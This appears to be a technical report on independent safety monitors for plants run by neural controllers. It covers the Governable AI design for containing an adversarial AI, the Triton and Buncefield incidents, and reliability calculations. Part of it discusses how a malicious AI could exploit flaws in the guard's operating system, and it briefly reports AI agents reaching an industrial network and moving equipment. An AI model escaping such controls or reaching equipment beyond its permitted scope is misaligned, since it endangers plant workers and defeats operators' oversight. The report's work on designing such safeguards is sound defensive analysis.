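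The group wrote the guard's rules in C, checked them with formal analysis tools, and used another tool to turn the code into a circuit. The analysis is manageable because it covers only the guard, not the whole control system. However, the proofs apply to the C code and ignore low-level timing, so engineers also have to trust the tool that produces the circuit.

Operators sometimes need to change a limit, for example as a motor ages. The guard accepts an authenticated change over the network, but only between a minimum and maximum stored in the circuit. On the vessel, the operators might be able to set the trip anywhere between 95 and 106 °C. Even with a stolen password, nobody could raise it to 115 °C without physical access to the guard.

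In one experiment, the guard protected a simulated motor whose average speed had to stay below 2.0 (in arbitrary units). A PID controller ran the motor, and a copy of it ran ahead of real time with a model of the motor to predict the next 200 milliseconds. When the target speed jumped to 2.5, the guard predicted a violation and switched to the backup controller before the motor exceeded the limit. The guard's checks took about one microsecond, a thousandth of the motor's control cycle.

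Later in the run, after the experimenters had raised the limit to 2.75, the motor briefly exceeded it. The guard did not act because it was checking an average over 400 milliseconds. Averaging is fine for a motor that can tolerate a short overshoot, but the guard would have to check every reading against the vessel's 110 °C limit.

A second experiment used a real robot that carried cargo between two stations. The controller and the guard ran on separate chips, and the guard compared each command with the robot's current task. A command to release the cargo is fine at a station but not between stations. The experimenters injected malicious commands while the robot was working, and the guard blocked all of them.

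Both experiments used conventional controllers. The basic checks, like those of a Simplex monitor, should work just as well with a neural controller. Prediction is harder with a neural controller because it needs a copy of the controller that runs faster than real time. One step of the PID controller took 280 nanoseconds, and a large network would take far longer. Prediction might still be practical on the vessel, where a few seconds of warning matter more than microseconds.

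The guard reads the same sensors as the controller, and the single-chip version also shares its power supply.

### Separate controllers and hardwired relays

Process plants usually give the safety system its own programmable controller, with its own processor, memory, power supply and wiring. This removes most of the shared hardware. But engineers still program the controller from a workstation, and if that workstation is on a network, an intruder may be able to use it too. The Triton attackers did this at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

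A trip amplifier can monitor a system without software. It compares a sensor's signal with a preset value and opens a relay when the signal crosses that value. Processing Magazine's *When less is more* (2025) argues that more refineries should use such devices in place of programmable controllers. These devices have no login and no program that someone could change remotely, and they can cost up to 85% less than programmable controllers. Engineers can also wire them so that a trip requires two of three sensors to agree.

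One product the article describes, SIS-TECH's Diamond-SIS, has reportedly run for over 20 years without a recorded failure. Everyone the article quotes works for SIS-TECH or for SOR, another instrument maker, and it gives no information on how many units are in use or how their owners record failures. Its central point is still convincing, because a device without software cannot have a software fault.

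Relays are a poor choice for complicated decisions, according to the article. Calculating a trip point that varies with the amount of water in the vessel would be awkward with relays, but the fixed trip point of 103 °C needs only one trip amplifier. The vessel could use both kinds of device. A programmable monitor on its own hardware would decide when to switch to the fallback controller, and a trip amplifier with its own thermometer would open the contactor at 103 °C, whatever the software did.

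### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much worse threat than a faulty controller. It assumes an AI of unlimited intelligence that wants to cause a catastrophe and knows every detail of the safeguards, including the source code. Its main example is a self-driving car.

The AI runs on its own computer. The car's sensors, steering, motor and brakes connect to a separate controller instead, so the AI can reach the car only through that controller. A program on the controller, the rule enforcement module, checks each command against a set of rules and the car's current state, then passes it on, adjusts it or blocks it. For example, if the AI outputs a steering angle that is too sharp for the current speed, the module reduces it to the largest permitted angle.

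Subject experts, such as traffic specialists, write the rules in nearly ordinary language, and an interpreter translates them into a formal language that forbids recursion and randomness. This keeps the module simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and, in principle, verify completely.

The rest of the design prevents the AI from replacing the rules. Two signing terminals, one for the rules and one for the module's software, stay offline and switched off except when needed. To approve a new set of rules, an official plugs a USB key into the rules terminal, which computes a hash of the rules, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. A chip in the USB key signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. The car's controller then recomputes the hash and accepts the rules only if the signature matches. The scheme can also require several officials to sign. A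 security chip in the controller checks the operating system and the module at startup, much like the secure boot that Hounsinou and colleagues tested.

This lets the controller overrule the AI. The design has no separate way to cut power to the actuators or restart the AI.

### What the prototype showed

Wang and colleagues tested the rule enforcement module by having GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, find a route across a grid with blocked squares. They ran the test ten times on each of ten random maps per grid size. With the module, the model succeeded in every attempt, compared with 90% of attempts on 3 × 3 grids, 70% on 5 × 5 grids and 10% on 7 × 7 grids without it.

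Retries contributed a lot to the perfect score. Whenever the model proposed an illegal step, the module returned the rule that the step had broken, and the model tried again until it complied. A grid doesn't change between attempts, but the water in the vessel would keep warming.

To test tampering, the researchers altered the module's program file and the rules, and in each case the operating system did not load the altered version. It also blocked a different program from opening the actuator port directly. These tests show that standard tools can enforce the signatures and the access rule, but they did not include an attack on the operating system itself.

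### Does the proof cover the plant?

Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof that every command reaching the actuators is acceptable. Let c be the AI's command, s the state of the car or plant, and q a set of rules. The function rectify gives the module's output, which may be the original command or a corrected one. The proof assumes that people can write rules q such that, in any state,

rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s) for every command c

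The cryptographic part of the proof shows that the controller has loaded the genuine module and rules, so the module's output is rectify(c, q, s). The proof assumes that the rules are good enough to make this output acceptable.

It contains no equation for how the car or plant responds to a command. If the vessel's rules allowed any heater power below 110 °C and none at or above it, the neural controller could obey them throughout and still overheat the water, because heat stored in the element would keep warming the water after the power was cut. Wang and colleagues assume that the rules are adequate, and could fairly reply that these are not. But then their assumption requires the right trip point to have been found already, and finding it is the hard part of protecting the vessel.

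They consider the completeness of the rules to be outside the technology's scope, and they want governance experts to update the rules without technical help. That may work for a speed limit, but an engineer has to derive the vessel's trip point.

The gap could be narrowed by restricting Acceptable(s) to commands that keep the plant inside the recoverable set until the next check. The module would then enforce the same condition as a Simplex monitor. A proof about the plant, which Wang and colleagues do not attempt, would also require a model of the plant, accurate sensors, and actuators that carry out the module's commands.

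Blocking a command can also leave the vessel's heater running at full power. When the module rejects a command outright, it replaces the command with "no operation", which in the prototype means sending nothing to the actuator, so a heater that holds its last setting would stay on. The formal definitions also treat silence from the AI as a command, so a rule could replace that silence with an order to switch off, but somebody has to write the rule and make the module apply it on a timer.

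The proof excludes physical attacks, on the assumption that the AI can act only through software and networks. This is reasonable for an AI without a robot arm. But the proof also doesn't cover ordinary hardware faults, such as a welded contactor, which are more likely to cause trouble in most plants.

A more serious weakness is that the signatures prove the operating system is genuine when it loads, but not that it is free of flaws an attacker could exploit while it is running. The prototype uses Linux, which is far too large to verify completely, and an AI of unlimited intelligence would presumably find a flaw it could trigger through the messages it is allowed to send. Linux would also fail Lerner's requirement that engineers analyse the entire trusted component. A small hardware guard like Lerner's would be a better place for the rules.

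The signatures also rest on the assumption that an attacker has no mathematical shortcut and would have to guess the key. Wang and colleagues calculate that trying every possible 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even with a 128-core processor for every person on Earth.

### Safety controllers as software on shared computers

Wang and colleagues add hardware to separate the AI from its safeguards, but some industrial suppliers are removing dedicated hardware from safety controllers. CODESYS, a German maker of control software, sells a safety controller that runs as a program on an ordinary industrial computer. In January 2025, CODESYS announced that the testing company TÜV Süd had certified the controller for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second-highest of four reliability grades (CODESYS, 2025).

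Dedicated safety controllers often use two processors and compare their results. CODESYS's *Coded Processing in virtual safety controllers* (2023) describes a software safety controller that uses only one processor core. The controller runs the safety program twice in a row, once normally and once with coded numbers, and constantly compares the results.

A simple form of coding multiplies every number by 97. The temperatures 80 and 26 become 7,760 and 2,522, and their sum, 10,282, is also a multiple of 97, representing 106. If a hardware fault flips one bit in any of these numbers, the result is no longer a multiple of 97, so the program can detect the error.

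A report by TÜV SÜD (2019) describes Siemens safety controllers that used coded processing on single-channel hardware before these products existed. Those controllers were dedicated devices, but the safety program can now run on a general-purpose computer alongside other software.

The case for doing so rests mainly on cost and flexibility. CODESYS says its system saves on hardware and wiring and can handle applications of any size. On its product page, the company adds that customers can use the latest processors without having the hardware certified, and can update the software easily. Siemens has a competing product, the S7-1500V F. Automation World's *Failsafe Virtual PLC* (2025) reports that it also has TÜV approval, supports safety functions up to SIL 3, needs no special hardware and was in use with pilot customers by March 2025. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Fail-safe virtual controllers*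 (2025) describes the better-known installation at Audi's Neckarsulm plant, where the car body assembly line uses the ordinary version of the controller, not the fail-safe one.

The response would be fast enough for the vessel. The CODESYS data sheet gives the response time as twice the sum of the watchdog time and the safety program's cycle time. With a watchdog time of 60 milliseconds and a cycle time of 40 milliseconds, the response takes 0.2 seconds, exactly what the vessel's time budget allows for the logic.

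Coded processing detects errors in the computer's arithmetic, but not a wrong rule. Both runs use the same safety program, so a trip temperature wrongly set to 116 °C instead of 106 °C would pass the comparison. Two identical hardware processors would also miss this error, so this limitation is no reason to prefer dedicated hardware.

A shared operating system or clock is a stronger reason to keep the monitor separate. CODESYS runs each application in a separate container, a package that isolates a program from others on the same computer. Containers normally share one operating system, so they separate programs less strictly than a hypervisor does. Programs on the same computer also share a clock, and a program cannot detect from that clock alone that it has slowed down. *SALZ Automation virtual safety PLC on Advantech hardware*, a video blog's account of a trade demonstration, describes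 a setup in which a second computer supplies an independent time signal.

CODESYS also advertises a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which normally means that a safety function still works after one hardware fault. But if the only processor core fails, both runs of the program stop. The vessel then stays safe only if the output module cuts the current to the contactor instead of holding its last output value.

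The two sides differ most over easy updates. CODESYS considers them an advantage, but under Lerner's requirements, any way of changing the rules is a possible way in for an attacker. Pete Fuller of SIS-TECH makes the same point in Processing Magazine: "Hardware doesn't need a firewall." Updates may be worth the risk for a plant that reconfigures its production line every month, but the limit on the vessel may not change for twenty years, so making it easy to update may add risk for little benefit.

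Companies on both sides have a commercial interest. CODESYS earns money from licences, and Siemens sells both virtual and dedicated controllers. Intel's *CODESYS Virtual PLC + SIL3 SoftSafety on OnLogic HX521* promotes the idea because the software runs on Intel's standard processors. SOR and SIS-TECH sell the relays. The TÜV certificates are the best outside evidence, but they apply to the products, and a plant still has to show that its own installation keeps protection and control separate. None of these accounts compares failure rates in service.

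Another reason to keep the override controller off the neural controller's computer is that cutting power to a shared machine would switch off both, and each restart would leave the vessel without a monitor for 40 seconds. A software safety controller could still do the job if it had its own computer, thermometer and power supply, but the plant would then lose much of the saving.

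## What is the record of independent safety devices?

Plants and aircraft have had separate protective devices for decades, and official reports describe in detail how a few of them worked or failed. None of the main cases here involves a neural controller. They also can't provide a failure rate, because investigators report on explosions far more often than on successful automatic shutdowns. The cases do show how a device can look sound in a design drawing and still do nothing when it is needed.

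### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

A fighter aircraft in working order can fly into the ground because its pilot is distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

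According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to examine the ground around the aircraft and along its projected path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software takes over at the last instant and pulls up. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, though Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system.

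This is close to the rule a Simplex monitor follows. The last instant is the edge of the recoverable set, because a moment later even the hardest pull-up would not prevent a crash. Acting so late also reduces unnecessary interference with the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 300 metres in three seconds, so a system that acted three seconds early would interrupt many safe manoeuvres.

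The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The summary is undated, so the count may now be higher. One save is especially convincing because the pilot had passed out and could not have recovered alone. Jackman (2016) describes the cockpit video of it in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. When the pilot is awake, someone has to judge whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system.

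The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If so, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths (98% of 75%). This is a prediction, and checking it would require counting the aircraft that hit the ground with the system installed. The summary gives no rate of unwanted activations, which matters because a pilot who had lost control to the system several times for no reason would be tempted to use the override.

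Auto GCAS is a software update that relies on hardware the aircraft already carries, which Lerner's requirements would not allow. It still works well because it guards against the pilot's mistakes, and whatever makes a pilot black out does not affect the software. A monitor that shared a computer with a neural controller could fail from the same cause as the controller.

### The overfill switch at Buncefield

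Buncefield was a large fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. Britain's safety and environmental regulators, together called the Competent Authority, published the official account of its destruction, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and could set off three alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch sat above the highest of these alarm levels. If the petrol reached it, the switch was meant to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The gauge was part of the basic process control system, and the switch served as a safety instrumented system.

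The gauge stuck at 03:05, so its reading never reached any of the alarm levels while the tank kept filling. The petrol then rose past the switch, which did nothing, and at 05:37 it began to spill from the roof. A vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door was nearly empty because it was early on a Sunday.

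The switch had failed for want of a padlock. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise and lift a weight, which moved a magnet and operated the switch. A lever on the outside let a technician test the switch without filling the tank. It had three positions:

| Lever position | Intended use | Effect on Tank 912's switch |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Testing | Sets off the alarm as if the lid had risen |
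| Horizontal | Normal operation | The switch responds to the lid |
| Down | Testing a switch that detects low levels | The switch cannot respond to the lid |

The padlock held the lever horizontal. Without it, a technician could leave the lever down after a test, or the lever could fall by itself. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, seems to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained its real purpose, and nobody at the depot knew it either.

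Testing therefore gave false reassurance, because a technician could raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the switch disabled. The test showed that the switch could work, but there was no indication after the test of whether it still did.

The switch had its own sensor and its own route to the valves, so a drawing would show it as separate from the gauge. Tank 912 had never needed the lever's lower position, and TAV later remedied the problem with a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is much better than a warning in the manual because it works even if a technician has never heard of the danger.

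### Months without protection

There had been many signs of problems with both devices. The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it happened.

The switch's predecessor had also failed. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that it was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until 1 July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, also ran without a working switch, for at least nine months. Running a tank this way amounts to a bypass, a deliberate decision to operate without a protective function. Each bypass presumably began as a short wait for a repair. No rule set a deadline for taking a tank out of use, so each bypass lasted as long as the repair took.

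The Competent Authority found that the weakness of each device made the depot depend more on the other. The gauge was unreliable, and the switch was often disabled. Supervisors also routinely used the gauge's alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. This made the alarms part of normal control and left the switch as the only automatic protection.

Stopping the flow by hand would also have been difficult. The control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Apart from the switch, staff could shut the pipeline in an emergency only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual alarm point on a neighbouring company's site.

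Investigators traced these faults to management. Keeping fuel moving had become the main concern, and audits checked whether safety procedures existed but not whether anyone followed them. The judge who sentenced the companies blamed slackness and complacency more than cost cutting. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

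A good neural controller could make this kind of neglect more likely. If it kept the heated vessel at 80 °C for five years, the water would never come near the trip point, and normal operation would never reveal that the monitor had failed. Only a test would reveal it, and the monitor's calculated reliability depends heavily on the interval between tests.

### Triton reaches the safety controllers

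Intruders targeted the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They then crossed into the plant's control network and, by the end of the month, reached the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers.

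In June the intruders' software, later named Triton, accidentally shut down one of the controllers and halted the refinery for a week. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. E&E News reported in 2019 that they tested the controller on site and took it to a laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted with the intruders still inside its networks.

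On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again. Each controller had redundant processors that compared their programs, and the comparison had failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the failure to bugs in the malware. The refinery stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but had no physical damage.

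Triton's design gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of an employee of a Russian state research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from protecting the refinery while everything appeared normal.

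The shutdown is good evidence for self-checking hardware. When the processors disagreed, the controllers moved the plant to its safe state without first determining the cause. The cross-check in Wen and Tan's emergency stop uses the same principle. But the refinery was partly lucky, because the comparison caught a mistake in the attackers' work, and better malware might have passed it.

A disabled safety system does no harm by itself. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes a US government assessment that a process that is working correctly will keep working, and that the danger comes from a second, simultaneous attack on the process. If a neural controller were running the plant, an ordinary mistake by the controller would be enough to cause harm without a second attack, even months after the intruders had left.

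### An open network and a key in the wrong position

The refinery's safety controllers were no longer separate from the rest of its computers. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against best practice. A firewall and a buffer zone separated the office from the plant, and Idaho National Laboratory says the layout appeared proper. The problem was in the configuration, which a network diagram would not have shown.

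A second barrier was a key switch on the front panel of each controller. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is in the "program" position and refuses them in the "run" position. Engineers should turn the key to "program" only while they are working on the controller, and remove it afterwards. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that someone had left in "program", which was another bypass left in place after it was no longer needed.

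Operators at the Petro Rabigh refinery saw warnings from the controllers while the intruders were loading their software, but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. The FBI now recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the "program" position, which is worth having even though a similar alarm made no difference at Petro Rabigh.

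Security specialists at first disagreed about whether the controllers were flawed. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an American security company, concluded that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. Later investigations found one, which Schneider Electric corrected in a version released in June 2018, though the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. Correcting the flaw matters less than keeping the safety system separate, because an intruder who can use the programming workstation while the key is in "program" can already do most of what an engineer can.

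The FBI advises plants to put safety controllers on an isolated network and never to connect the workstations that program them to any other network. If other computers need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can let the data out without letting commands in. On the vessel, the neural controller could read the override controller's thermometer through such a gateway.

This advice is becoming more urgent. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen reached an industrial control network and moved physical equipment. A neural controller built on a language model would already be connected to the plant's control network, because its job requires it, so the first barrier in its way would be the one around the safety controllers.

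### Testing and bypassing the vessel's trip

A useful test of the vessel's trip has to cover every part of it. A button that simulates a high reading would check the logic and the contactor but not the thermometer. In a better test, a technician takes the thermometer out of the vessel, dips it in oil at 110 °C and watches the contactor open.

This test carries a risk similar to that of the Buncefield lever, because the technician could leave the thermometer on the bench, where it would measure the temperature of the room and never cause a trip. The override controller can catch this by comparing its thermometer with the neural controller's. If one shows 20 °C and the other 80 °C, the heater should stay off until someone has found out why. Like the monitor's other extra signals, the comparison may cause a trip but must never cancel one.

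The plant may need hot water while a technician replaces the trip thermometer. A bypass switch with a timer would disable the trip for, say, 30 minutes, then restore it even if the work was unfinished. During the bypass, the fallback controller should run the heater, with a person beside the stop button.

The programming key can be safer than the one at Petro Rabigh if it has a contact in the circuit that feeds the contactor's coil. Turning the key to "program" would then switch the heater off, so nobody could leave it there by accident for long. This shutdown is acceptable for the vessel because its limit will rarely change, whereas a refinery could hardly be shut down for every change to its safety program.

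An unexplained trip also deserves more suspicion than the one in June 2017 received. If the override controller opens the contactor while the water is at 80 °C, the most likely cause is still a loose wire or a worn relay. But before restarting the heater, an engineer should compare the program in the override controller with the approved copy, using a computer that has never been connected to the plant's network.

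## How reliable must it be, and can that be calculated?

No protective device works every time, so engineers decide how often an override controller may fail and then calculate whether a design meets that limit. This method works well for parts that wear out or break. It is harder to apply when a neural controller runs the plant, because the calculation also depends on how often the neural controller causes trouble.

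### From tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

A demand is an occasion on which the device must act to prevent harm. Multiplying the number of demands per year by the probability that the device fails on demand gives the expected number of accidents per year. An engineer can therefore find the largest acceptable probability of failure on demand by dividing the limit on accidents per year by the number of demands per year.

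Suppose that the vessel starts to overheat once every ten years, and that the owner will accept one accident (water above 110 °C) in 2,000 years. That is 0.1 demands on the device and 0.0005 accidents a year, so the device may fail on at most 0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005 of demands, or one in 200. If an accident could kill several people instead of injuring one, the owner would need a much lower limit.

Most plants have several sources of demands. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an imaginary fuel tank that could overflow and explode as Buncefield's did. Five events could start the overflow. In one, staff open the valves to the wrong tank on one fill in 200, or 0.25 times a year at 50 fills a year. Chambers multiplies this by the chances of delayed ignition (0.8) and calm weather (0.03), and by 0.1 for each of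 three existing safeguards, to get 6 × 10⁻⁶ explosions a year from this event.

Together, the five events would cause 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ explosions a year. The limit is 10⁻⁷, so an additional safety function may fail on at most 0.0046 of demands. Analysts who looked at one event at a time would have allowed 0.017, the limit for the most demanding event, and accepted a device that fails almost four times too often.

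IEC (2003), in its process-industry standard IEC 61511-1, sorts these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

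A value on the boundary between two safety integrity levels (SILs) belongs to the lower one. *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. The vessel's requirement of 0.005 is therefore SIL 2, and it applies to the whole chain from the thermometer to the contactor.

### One device, tested once a year

Many dangerous failures, such as a welded contactor, stay hidden until a test or a demand. Let λ be the rate of these undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests. The chance that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this chance over the whole interval:

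average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the average is 0.0044. This means the device is out of order for about 38 hours in an average year without anyone knowing. The average of 0.0044 narrowly meets the vessel's requirement of 0.005.

By this formula, halving the test interval halves the probability of failure, as long as the test covers every part. Suppose the thermometer accounts for 40% of λ, the logic for 10% and the contactor for 50%. If technicians test the logic and contactor every year but the thermometer only every ten years, the thermometer contributes 0.0175 to the probability of failure. The total rises to about 0.020, and the device drops to SIL 1. Testing the thermometer and logic yearly and the contactor monthly would bring the total down to 0.0024.

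Engineers can't measure a failure rate this low at one plant. At 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a technician who tests a device every year would expect to find a failure about once in 114 years. Engineers therefore rely on records from many similar devices.

### What a second device adds

Suppose the vessel has two of these devices and either can cut the heater's power. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)². The average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is 170 times lower than for one device.

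In practice, they also have common-cause failures. A widely used model assumes that these make up a fixed fraction, β, of all failures. Lundteigen and Rausand treat these failures as an extra device that both halves of the system depend on. With β = 10%, the calculation becomes

[(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

The common cause accounts for about 95% of the total. A second device is still worth having, because it cuts the probability of failure almost tenfold and takes the vessel from SIL 2 to SIL 3. But a third identical device would barely help, since the total would fall to 0.00044. Reducing β to 5% would lower the total for two devices to 0.00024. After the second device, money is better spent on making the two devices different, for instance by pairing a programmable monitor with a trip amplifier from another manufacturer.

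The 10% is only an assumption, and the result is almost proportional to it. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) provides checklists for particular kinds of equipment and values of β based on operational experience, which are a better starting point than a round number.

### How often does a neural controller cause a demand?

Designers commonly assume that an ordinary controller will cause one demand in ten years. The IEC standard does not allow them to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to one in ten. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American counterpart of the standard since 1994, explains the rule in the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast. He considers the figure very pessimistic for most control loops, since it implies ten failures a year even in a small plant with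 100 loops. But a designer who wants to claim a lower rate must design, document and test the controller as a SIL 1 safety device, because SIL 1 begins at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The rule limits what designers can assume, but it does not show that a particular controller has a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁵. HSE expects evidence for the claimed rate, such as operating experience in a similar application or data from industry databases. It also says plants should treat a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and assess its risks accordingly.

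Neural controllers have no established failure rate, and establishing one would be hard. Ordinary control loops are similar enough that experience at one plant is useful at another, but a neural controller learns from data about its own plant. How often it issues dangerous commands depends on how often that plant enters conditions the network handles badly. A fixed network repeats its mistakes whenever the same inputs return, so these mistakes fit the IEC's definition of a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design or how people use the system. Statistics cannot predict the rate of systematic failures, which is why the IEC distinguishes them from random hardware failures.

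A good operating record helps, but it takes many years to show that problems are rare. The distillation column at Yokkaichi has reportedly run for more than four years without model-related problems. Even if such problems occurred at random 0.75 times a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Four good years are therefore strong evidence against monthly problems, but not against one every two years. Showing with the same confidence that problems occur no more than once every ten years would take about 30 years without one.

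Retraining can make the record obsolete, because each update installs a network with no operating history. An update may improve average performance but make the network worse in a rare situation, such as a cold start with the vessel half full. Many demands come from rare situations, so a few good weeks after an update are weak evidence of the new demand rate. Engineers could freeze the network between reviews to let a record build up, but it would then learn more slowly.

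### When demands become frequent

With one demand in ten years, a single device on the vessel allows about 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 accidents a year. The same multiplication gives too high a figure if a neural controller causes ten demands a year. The result is 0.044 accidents a year, but the device fails only 0.00876 times a year, and each failure leads to at most one accident if someone repairs the device afterwards.

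The multiplication goes wrong because it treats every demand as a separate chance of an accident. With a demand every five weeks, an accident usually reveals a failed device long before the yearly test. If demands arrive at random d times a year, and λ and T are also in years, then

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)]

The term in square brackets is the chance that a demand arrives between the failure and the next test. It is close to dT/2 when demands are rare, which gives the low-demand formula again, and close to 1 when they are frequent.

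| Demands per year | Low-demand formula, accidents per year | Full formula, accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0079 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0087 |

As demands become more frequent, the accident rate approaches the device's dangerous failure rate, about 0.009 a year. At ten demands a year, the accident rate is 16 times the owner's limit of 0.0005 a year. A device with 10⁻⁶ failures per hour that was SIL 2 for rare demands is also only SIL 1 for frequent ones.

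This ceiling is useful because it holds however badly the neural controller behaves, provided that the device stops every demand while it is working. A designer who doesn't know how often the network will cause demands can make the device's failure rate itself meet the accident limit. For the vessel, that means 0.0005 ÷ 8,760, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is SIL 3. Not knowing the demand rate therefore raises the requirement one level above that for an ordinary controller.

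More frequent testing is an alternative, but it soon becomes impractical. At ten demands a year, a single device would need testing about every four days to meet the limit. HSE's rule of thumb, that the test interval should be about a tenth of the time between demands, gives almost the same answer. Two devices with 10% common-cause failures and a yearly test would still allow about 0.0008 accidents a year.

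It is better to reduce the number of demands that reach the contactor. The vessel's override controller is already meant to do this by switching to the fallback controller at 102 °C. If the fallback controller is ordinary equipment, IEC allows designers to credit it with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal says that a control loop that caused the problem should generally get no credit for preventing the accident. Limits programmed into the neural controller therefore shouldn't count, but a fallback controller with its own hardware and thermometer could. If it stopped nine of the ten demands each year, one would reach the contactors, and the two trip devices would allow about 0.0003 accidents a year, which meets the limit.

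### Spurious trips and the temptation to bypass

Spurious trips can be expensive. Drives & Controls' *PLC safety concept ‘can save $300,000 a year’* quotes a product manager at the automation company ABB, who says a stopped production line loses $20,000 a minute on average. At that rate, a 15-minute stop would cost $300,000. ABB was promoting a controller that avoids such stops, and a small heated vessel would lose far less, but the incentive to avoid spurious trips is similar.

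Restarting after a trip may cause more loss than the stop itself. Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, which operators have to purge of gas and relight after a trip. The delay can spoil the product or force them to restart a reactor. Some companies therefore turn the flame down to a minimum first and delay the trip, which is safe if the heater's tubes can withstand the wait. The vessel's switch to the fallback controller has the same purpose, but at 106 °C the vessel's contactor must act without delay.

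Adding a second device that can trip alone makes spurious trips more common, because either device can now stop the heater by mistake. Requiring both devices to signal a trip solves this but weakens the protection, since one dangerous failure is enough to prevent a trip. The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which the heater stops when any two of three devices signal a trip.

The table below compares these arrangements, assuming that each device gives a false trip signal once every ten years, that 10% of failures of either kind have a common cause, and that technicians repair a device within a day of a false signal.

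| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.0044 | 10 years |
| Two devices, either can trip | 0.00046 | 5 years |
| Two devices, both must agree | 0.0083 | 100 years |
| Three devices, any two must agree | 0.00050 | 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting gives almost the same protection as two devices that can each trip alone, with about a twentieth of the spurious trips. This estimate of protection may be slightly optimistic, because an event that disables just two of the three devices prevents a trip. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a Norwegian method that adjusts the common-cause failure term according to the voting arrangement.

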